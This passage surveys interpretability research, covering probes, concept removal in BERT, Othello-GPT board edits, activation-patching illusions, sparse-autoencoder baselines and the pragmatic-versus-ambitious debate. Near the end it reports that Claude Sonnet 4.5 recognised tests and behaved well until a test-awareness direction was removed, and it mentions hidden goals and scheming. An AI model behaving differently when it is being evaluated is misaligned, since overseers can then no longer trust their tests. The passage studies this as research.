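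Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy from the past-tense networks and 80% to 83% from the ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Most of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. The researchers had taken these from an earlier training run on other text. When they started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense dropped to 61–64% and again differed little between the two kinds of network.

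In an artificial version of the task, a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the answer. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

These experiments show that a network can encode a concept that wasn't useful for its training task, though they don't quite show that the concept has no effect on the network's outputs. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might behave oddly on present-tense ones, and finding out requires an intervention.

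### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a concept from a model's activations and checking whether its predictions got worse. They used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Their procedure was:

1. Train a linear classifier to read the concept from the last layer's activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on, and leave the rest of the activations alone.
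3. Repeat with new classifiers until none does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the remaining activations.
5. Compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

For a single direction w of length 1, the removal step is

```
new activations = h − (w·h)·w
```

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

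| Concept | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 broad categories | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six concepts and found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy on a concept and the damage from removing it. For example, a probe could detect phrase boundaries quite well, but removing the information about them did no damage.

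The finding on phrase boundaries has limits. In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and 56.2% without phrase ends. Random removal left accuracy at 57.5% and 57.3%, so the boundaries may matter a little there. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers but no longer in the last one.

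A larger problem is that removing a concept can damage other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the concepts. For two, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal. With 45 fine-grained parts of speech, BERT got 14.6% of words right after targeted removal and 4.9% after random removal. The procedure had removed 765 directions, and BERT has only 768 activations per word at each layer, so almost nothing was left in either case.

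They then tried two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection removes only one direction per category, the difference between the category's average activations and the average for all the others. LEACE (*LEACE*, 2023) removes everything that a linear classifier could use to read the concept.

| Concept | Mean projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
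|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The conclusion that BERT uses part of speech is now better supported. But the drop in accuracy for the 12 broad categories shrinks from 32 percentage points in the original study to 7 or 4, so much of the original drop probably came from damage to other information. The remaining effect also varies by part of speech. With mean projection, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 88% to 21%, while accuracy on verbs did not change.

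Both teams also checked that they had removed the right concept by giving BERT the correct labels as an extra input and retraining its final step. In the later study, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE. This is evidence that the removed concept was part of speech, but the test is lenient, because Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels improves accuracy by three or four points even when nothing has been removed.

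No removal method can separate concepts that always occur together. Suppose x3 always equals x1 in the data for the small network. When x3 is on, h1 averages 0.5 and h2 is 1, and when x3 is off, both are 0. Mean projection therefore removes the direction (0.5, 1), which turns the hidden activations (1, 1) into (0.4, −0.2). The output falls from 1 to 0.4, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses x3. If x3 were independent of the other inputs, the direction would be (0, 1), and removing it would correctly leave the output unchanged. LEACE would have the same problem, because it has to remove everything that helps to predict x3, and in this data that includes h1.

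### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that a network uses a concept comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move has to trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player needs to know the colour of the discs on the board to tell which moves are legal.

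In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 and F4, without the rules or any picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.3% for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

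A probe with one hidden layer predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. On the untrained network, the error rate at that layer was 26.2%. So training had led the network to encode the board.

To test whether the network used it, the researchers picked a square and changed the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for instance from a white disc to a black one. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers also take in unedited information from earlier in the game. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If that board allowed eight moves, they took the eight most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

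The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that cannot arise in legal play. The second result is especially convincing because no training game could have contained those boards.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move changed. This method is occlusion applied to a concept inside the network instead of to the input. The squares with the largest effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

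The first probes used slightly the wrong labels for the concept. Linear probes for black, white and empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75%. The edits also became simpler. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

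Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They found that these models also learned the layout of the board, so the result is not limited to one small network.

Even here, the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first represented the whole board correctly and which first predicted the legal moves correctly. From about the middle of a game, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer. The network may have a shortcut for late positions, where most of the few empty squares are legal moves. But editing the board representation in 1,000 late positions changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average. A successful edit therefore shows that a representation can control the output,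 but the network may often reach its answer another way.

Othello is also an unusually easy case. A short program can compute the true board and list every legal move, so researchers know exactly what an edit should do. They have no such program for a concept like "the user is joking".

### Edits along directions a model does not use

An edit can also change the output through a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens in activation patching, where researchers copy part of the model's activations on one input into its run on another.

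In the small network, take the inputs (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which differ only in x3. The output is 0 for both. Now copy the activations from the first to the second, but only along the direction halfway between h1 and h2:

```
hidden activations for (0, 0, 1)        (0, 1)       output 0
hidden activations for (0, 0, 0)        (0, 0)       output 0
after copying along (1, 1)/√2           (0.5, 0.5)   output 0.5
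```

The edit makes x3 appear to affect the output, although the network doesn't use it. The chosen direction combines h2, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with h1, which could affect the output but is zero for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h1 dormant. The difference in h2 determines how far the edit moves the activations, and part of that movement makes h1 nonzero, which changes the output.

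They found the same thing in a language model completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One direction in an MLP layer appeared to carry the positions of the two names, even though earlier research had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The direction came from distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until copying it has the intended effect on the output.

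Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for name position in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

A simple check is to copy the whole state as well. In the small network, this turns (0, 0) into (0, 1) and the output stays at 0, so the effect of 0.5 must come from the choice of direction. Copying along the remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output by −0.5, which exactly cancels the first effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that in any network the effects of the parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole, as long as the two states are close together. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the other way.

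On CausalGym, a benchmark for interpretability methods, directions found by distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Researchers had taken these scores as a sign that the method isolates concepts well. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of copying the whole state instead of rewarding ever larger effects. Directions trained with the original objective also had effects at places in the networks where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' account of dormant pathways, but a comparison with the whole state is useful whichever side is right.

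The Othello edits seem fairly safe from this objection. The directions came from probes trained to read the board, not to change the model's moves. Nanda and colleagues also edited the residual stream. The edits produced nearly all the legal moves for a new board, which would be a strange coincidence if they only switched on something dormant.

### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

The labels that people or language models give to sparse autoencoder features are another source of error, because they can sound sensible even when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible features. Like saliency maps that persist after randomisation, those features can't reflect anything the transformer learned in training.

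The likely reason is that text has its own structure. Even a random network produces similar activations for similar inputs, which is why probes on the untrained Othello-GPT did better than a constant guess. A feature from a trained network may still be real, but a sensible label is poor evidence that it is.

Another difficulty is that the features depend on chance. Biderman and colleagues cite a result by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features from the same data. Each set may contain real patterns, since a model could have more concepts than one dictionary can hold. But then no single dictionary is a complete list of the model's concepts, and a concept's absence from one run means little. (Single neurons don't have this problem, because the model fixes them.)

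In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested the method on artificial data built from known directions. Each example was the sum of about 20 directions, with random strengths, drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder captured about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

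They then used the language model Gemma-2-2B to compare normal autoencoders with versions that could not learn freely. One kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values. Another fixed the encoder, which determines when each unit is active. A third let the directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

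- **Rebuilding the activations:** A normal autoencoder captured 85% of the variation, the version with limited movement 79%, and the two with fixed parts 58% and 60%.
- **Labels:** A language model used each unit's label to guess which texts would activate it. It was right 90% of the time for normal units and 88% for those with limited movement. With a fixed encoder, about 30% of the units scored above 70%.
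- **Finding a concept with one unit:** In one comparison, the best single unit identified a given concept, such as the sentiment of a review, with 70% accuracy in both the normal version and the one with fixed directions.
- **Editing facts:** The aim was to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. Normal autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, those with limited movement up to 0.78, and those with fixed directions 0.57 to 0.62.

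The third result shows that a match between one unit and a concept can mean little, because the autoencoders had 73,728 units and some of them will fit almost any concept by chance.

The editing scores are no better as evidence that a unit stands for a concept. The test trains a program to choose which units to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and rewards it for the intended change. There are so many units that the program can score fairly well even when their directions are random. Tanyel and Ayvaz's objection to directions trained for their effect seems to apply too.

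But most of the near-ties come from the version with limited movement, which is not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point, so it can still learn a lot. The versions with parts fixed at random did clearly worse at rebuilding activations and editing facts. Those two tests therefore detect some of what training adds, but not enough to confirm any particular feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and suggest that new designs should have to beat the random versions by a wide margin.

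### Encoded, used and correctly named

A probe with good controls can show that a model encodes a concept. Showing that the model uses it takes a removal or an edit, compared with an equally large change that has nothing to do with the concept. The examples above differ in how far the evidence goes:

| Concept | Encoded? | Used? | Correctly named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 in the small network | Yes | No | Yes |
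| Tense, in networks trained only on the past tense | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Part of speech in BERT | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Phrase boundaries in BERT | Yes | Hardly, at the last layer | Unclear |
| The board in Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "mine" and "yours" |
| A labelled unit in a sparse autoencoder | Often | Unclear without an edit | Unclear without a stricter test |

A concept's name is usually the hardest part to establish, because a wrong name can fit most of the data. The best evidence comes from cases where two possible names predict different results. For example, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing when Black is about to move and opposite things when White is, so a probe trained on both players' turns could distinguish them.

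## Does predicting a model's outputs show how it computes them?

The surrogate rule "x2 and x3" matches the small network whenever x3 equals x1, but it is right on only six of the eight possible inputs. The network outputs 1 on (1, 1, 0) and 0 on (0, 1, 1), while the rule gives the opposite outputs. The rule also uses x3 where the network uses x1, so someone relying on it to change an output from 1 to 0 might set x3 to 0, which would have no effect.

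Even a rule that is right on all eight inputs leaves something open. Here is another network that computes "x1 and x2":

```
k1 = x1
k2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
f  = k1 − k2
```

This network starts from x1 and subtracts x1 again if x2 is off. The correct rule predicts both networks perfectly, but they respond differently to an intervention. Setting k2 to zero makes this network output 1 on (1, 0, 0), while setting either hidden unit of the original network to zero never does. Their outputs also differ on inputs between 0 and 1, such as (0.8, 0.8, 0), where the original outputs 0.2 and this one outputs 0.8.

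Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts, a valid mechanistic explanation must not only make testable predictions but also refer to real parts of the network and trace a step-by-step causal chain through them.

### Predicting behaviour from the transcript alone

For language models, researchers rarely know the right answer in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a way to collect thousands of checkable predictions about ordinary behaviour:

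1. They sampled 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations.
2. A second language model read the responses and flagged behaviour that seemed unexpected.
3. An AI agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, sampled new responses, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.
4. Another model judged how well these experiments supported the agent's explanation.

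In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names apparently caused the error, since it occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent changed them to "a" and "b".

Each experiment became a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The agent's written explanations did not count as correct answers, since many were probably incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues define "explanation" as a claim about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation.

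They first tested whether looking inside a model helps to predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims, either from the transcript alone or with a tool that reads activations. The tools were sparse autoencoders, a natural language autoencoder, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change this, nor did a night of automatic tuning by Claude Fable 5.

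The transcript alone was quite informative. For Qwen3-8B, Opus had an AUC of 0.81 without any tool or any knowledge of what happened inside Qwen. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among claims where the edit mattered, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link only 0.6% of the time. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. Opus wrongly concluded from them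 that changing the default would make no difference, although it had got this right from the transcript.

This is evidence against tools that only read activations, but we can't infer much from it about methods that edit them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because editing the prompt would reveal the answer, and editing the activations would nearly do the same.

They then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict, with a yes or no, whether prompt edits would change their own behaviour. The training generalised to a setting it did not cover, in which a user says who they think was wrong in a personal dispute and the model then gives its verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion did change the verdict and 9% of the cases where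 it did not. On new investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUC.

Learning how a model tends to behave seems to be enough to make these predictions, without any ability to look inward. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen on data about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. An earlier study with the same two models did find an advantage for self-prediction, but only in the narrower setting of planted hints.

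### Explanations that help weak observers and mislead strong ones

A yes-or-no prediction is useful only to someone who has already thought of the right prompt edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to explain their behavior in a report listing the causes, the prompt edits that supported each one, and the edits that had made no difference.

The explanations were scored by simulatability, which is how much they help an observer predict the model's outputs. The observers were five other language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Before training, the explanations helped none of the five. After training, they helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones' predictions worse.

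The trained explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Suppose following an explanation leads to the right answer 70% of the time. An observer who would otherwise be right 60% of the time gains 10 percentage points by following it, and one who would otherwise be right 80% of the time loses 10. The explanation is the same in both cases, so neither number can measure how faithful it is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a correct explanation could also score badly. A weak observer may not know how to use it, and a strong one may have already worked out most of it from the transcript.

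The disputes allowed a more direct check because the researchers knew when the user's opinion had changed the verdict. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed the verdict to the opinion in 84% of those cases, and in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made no difference. It had learned to give a plausible reason, but not when that reason applied. The larger model did better, with its accuracy rising from 59% to 68% across the disputes and a set of exam questions with planted hints.

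Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can mislead in the same way. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. It wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. An observer who believed this would have expected the show's place on the list not to matter. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen picked it only four times.

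These results are less favourable than those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where explanations helped predict the behaviour of all 18 models. The tasks may explain the difference, since those models classified records with a few named features, whereas Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour in long, messy conversations.

### When knowing the mechanism improves the prediction

If a correct account of a model's mechanism is more useful than a rule that merely fits its outputs, it should predict them better when the inputs change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly.

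Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, needs a known mechanism. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model computes whether the answer is the first name or the second. Researchers had already found which part of the activations stores this. Huang and colleagues copy that part into the model's runs on other sentences that it completes correctly, such as one about Alice and Bob. If the stored value is "first", the model should now answer "Alice". The more reliably these copies produce the expected answers, the higher the method's estimate that the original answer is correct.

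They compared this with two common methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last prompt token to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They developed every method on ordinary inputs, then tested it on inputs changed in ways irrelevant to the task. The table gives the AUC for one change to each of the five tasks, using the best version of the confidence score.

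| Task and change | Llama's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing the sentence about two people, in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, with new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
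| Following an instruction, with a longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The price task shows why it is useful to test on changed inputs. With the usual currency format, the probe had an AUC of 0.96 and counterfactual simulation had 0.91, so anyone who tested only on familiar inputs would have chosen the probe. When the format changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.63.

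Locating the mechanism was not enough by itself to predict correctness reliably. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the activations that carry the intermediate result, its score on the price task also fell, from 0.96 to 0.69. They also found parts of early layers that strongly controlled the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes these parts correctly even when it makes a mistake later.

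The comparison somewhat favours counterfactual simulation, which runs the model many more times than the other methods. Counterfactual simulation also requires researchers to have found the mechanism first. On ordinary exam questions, which share little beyond their multiple-choice format, it did no better than confidence. Still, the results are decent evidence that a correct mechanism can be used to predict outputs where a rule fitted to past outputs fails. The contrast with Karvonen and colleagues' tools makes sense, since those tools identified concepts but did not show what the model did with them.

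### Many accounts of one network

Huang and colleagues used mechanisms that others had already identified, but the tests used to identify a mechanism may not single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do, using networks small enough to try every possibility. They borrowed the term *identifiable* from statistics, where it describes a quantity for which the data and assumptions allow only one value.

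Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. XOR is a good choice because a network can compute it in several ways. It could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or it could check for "x1 without x2" and "x2 without x1" and accept either.

One of the two usual ways to look for a mechanism is to search for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that gives the right outputs by itself, and then work out what each unit does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, the units in each circuit could be labelled as logical steps in about 536 different ways that were consistent with their activations.

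The alternative is to propose an algorithm first and then look for units that match its steps. A match is perfect if copying the units' activations from one input to another always has the effect the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. All of the accounts predict every output, and the 159 also predict the effects of these interventions.

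The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several tasks reduced the numbers but didn't remove the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

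Some of this variety is harmless. In the original small network, h1 and its connections form a perfect circuit, and so do h1 and h2 together. The second circuit only adds a useless unit, so it isn't a rival explanation. Counts in the thousands probably include many such near-duplicates. It is more serious when two different algorithms pass the same test, because if the network computes its outputs in only one way, at least one of the algorithms must misdescribe the steps.

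Méloux and colleagues consider stricter tests. A test could require researchers to account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. This would rule out h2 in the small network. Choosing the simplest account would not show which one is right, because several may be equally simple, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

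They also take seriously the reply that uniqueness may not matter. Wu and colleagues used this reply to defend distributed alignment search after Makelov and colleagues criticised the method for finding directions that work through dormant parts of a network. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls the model. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The reply holds for someone who needs only the predictions that two explanations share, but not when the explanations disagree about what the model will do on the next input or after the next edit.

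### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed related to the photographs. Some places matched by chance because the analysis compared so many without correcting for the number of comparisons.

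In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has similar problems. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

The comparison is only partly fair to the probe. A dead salmon has no information about the photographs, but an untrained network keeps some information about its input, as the untrained Othello-GPT did. The probe's accuracy is therefore real, but it does not show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

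Méloux and colleagues think adding the missing correction would not be enough to solve the problem. Cognitive scientists turned to brain imaging partly because different theories of the mind could explain the same behaviour. Interpretability researchers have similarly moved from studying outputs to studying activations, and then to interventions. But large networks often have several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself, so removing an important part may leave the output unchanged because another part takes over. The results of an intervention can then fit several incompatible explanations.

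As a minimum standard, they would compare every method's results with those from a network with random weights, as is already done for saliency maps, and count a result only if it clearly exceeds the random network's. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made others much weaker. They call this standard a very low bar. They would also treat an explanation as a surrogate model, state the range of questions it is meant to answer, including questions about interventions, and report how uncertain its answers are. The rule "x2 and x3" would pass if the range covered only inputs where x3 equals x1, but it would fail if the range included changing x3 alone.

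### What researchers should reward

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen to stand in for a larger goal, such as catching deception in future models.

The team bases its main argument on its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not say what a given improvement was good for. It learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but found that this was mostly false.

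The team also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete picture of the model, but it was enough to find the problem. (The direction might have contained something related to misalignment itself, which the team mentions but considers unlikely.)

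A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Even good proxy tasks can give different results, so a team that chose only one would reach the wrong conclusion about another. Google DeepMind's list of good tasks includes finding a goal that researchers have hidden in a model, and predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found that activation tools clearly help with hidden goals and similar planted behaviour, but not with predicting prompt changes. They suspect that narrow training leaves traces, such as a secret word that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the prompt. Natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, so nothing stands out in the activations.

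One reader of the DeepMind post objected that important science often comes from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned for the uses of their theories. The team accepts that some researchers should be guided by curiosity, but thinks too many already are.

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. With a debugger, a programmer can look at everything, and often finds that several assumptions were wrong. Looking inside a model matters most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may or may not be scheming. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

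Gao is still open to measuring explanations. One proposed test replaces a model's activations with the values that an explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs well. This is stricter than testing whether an explanation predicts outputs, because each internal step must also be right. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

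A commenter on Gao's essay argues that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty, the commenter says, would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network. The commenter also asks how aiming only for a more reliable answer would differ from the pragmatic approach. This objection seems strong against the word "fully" but weaker against Gao's tests, which can reward partial progress. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for immediate safety work and the ambitious one for guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. They add that most results of the ambitious approach still come from small, controlled settings.

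Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, suggest that both camps may be looking in the wrong place for evidence of what *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls propositional attitudes, such as believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Even if a probe can separate the sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false, the model might believe the first group or merely accept them for the task at hand, as a lawyer accepts a client's story. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same when the stakes change, while acceptance may shift with the stakes. A researcher has to observe the model in many situations to tell the two apart.

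Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and researchers studied their nervous systems by applying a signal to the whole fish. The researchers realised that prey produce narrower signals only after they watched the fish hunt. When they applied those narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the prompts, the available tools, the conversation history and the training, and using the resulting behaviour to guide any search inside the model.

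*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) replies in part that the contrast between behaviour and mechanism is misleading, because researchers need data on behaviour to propose a mechanism. Friedman and Duede would mostly agree, since they do not want mechanistic work to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case for them. It behaved spotlessly in tests because it recognised that it was being tested, and varying the tests would have helped only if it had failed to recognise some version as a test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may act differently under observation, but do not say how to design tests that account for this.

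### A test that could separate them

Three teams could study the same model with the same time and computing budget. The first could observe only the model's behaviour, in as many situations as it liked. The second would have to submit a mechanism, naming the parts involved and what each does. The third could use any method. The model should have both natural and planted behaviours, and the planted ones should be trained in by several methods so that the teams can't identify them by looking for a single kind of trace.

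Before anyone ran the model again, each team would commit to predictions about familiar prompts, unfamiliar prompts on which the teams disagreed, and the next version of the model. In the small network, (1, 1, 0) is an example of the second kind of prompt, because the rules "x1 and x2" and "x2 and x3" give different outputs for it. To check its account, the mechanism team should also predict what happens when the activations are edited, but it would be unfair to score a team that never looked inside the model on those predictions.

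If the mechanism team did no better on unfamiliar prompts and the next version of the model, Gao's main practical argument would be much weaker. If the free team did best on familiar prompts but fell behind on the others, its proxy tasks probably rewarded shortcuts. If the behaviour team missed something the model did only when it failed to recognise a test, observing the model in more situations was not enough.

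Parts of this test already exist. Huang and colleagues compared methods on unfamiliar inputs, but only for five narrow tasks whose mechanisms were at least partly known. Karvonen and colleagues used natural behaviours, but with tools that could only read activations. Neither group made predictions about a later version of the model, which is where Gao expects understanding to matter most.

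## Can a finished model be explained without its training history?

Two training runs can end with identical weights after very different histories. In the small network, let u and v be the weights on the hidden units, so that f = u·h1 + v·h2. Suppose training adjusts only u and v, which both start at 0.

In the first run, the early data contain only two inputs, (1, 1, 1) with a correct output of 1 and (0, 0, 0) with a correct output of 0. The two hidden units are equal on both inputs, so training raises u and v together until each is 0.5. The network now relies on x3, so it wrongly outputs 0.5 on (0, 0, 1). The later data contain all eight inputs, and training on them raises u to 1 and lowers v back to 0.

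In the second run, x3 is 0 in every training example. The gradient for v is therefore always 0, so v never changes while u rises to 1, and the network never relies on x3.

No study of the final weights can show which of the two runs produced them, but many questions can be answered without knowing. Both networks compute "x1 and x2", x3 gets an attribution score of zero in both, and deleting h2 doesn't change the output of either. Explaining why the network contains an unused unit does require knowing the run, because h2 had a use earlier in the first run but never had one in the second.

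The training history also matters for predicting the next model. If the developers start v at 0.3 instead of 0, the first training procedure still brings it down to 0, but the second leaves it at 0.3, so the new network outputs 0.3 on (0, 0, 1).

### Class-selective neurons

Many units in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. Such units are appealing as explanations because they suggest a simple account of what the network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this property as

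```
selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)
```

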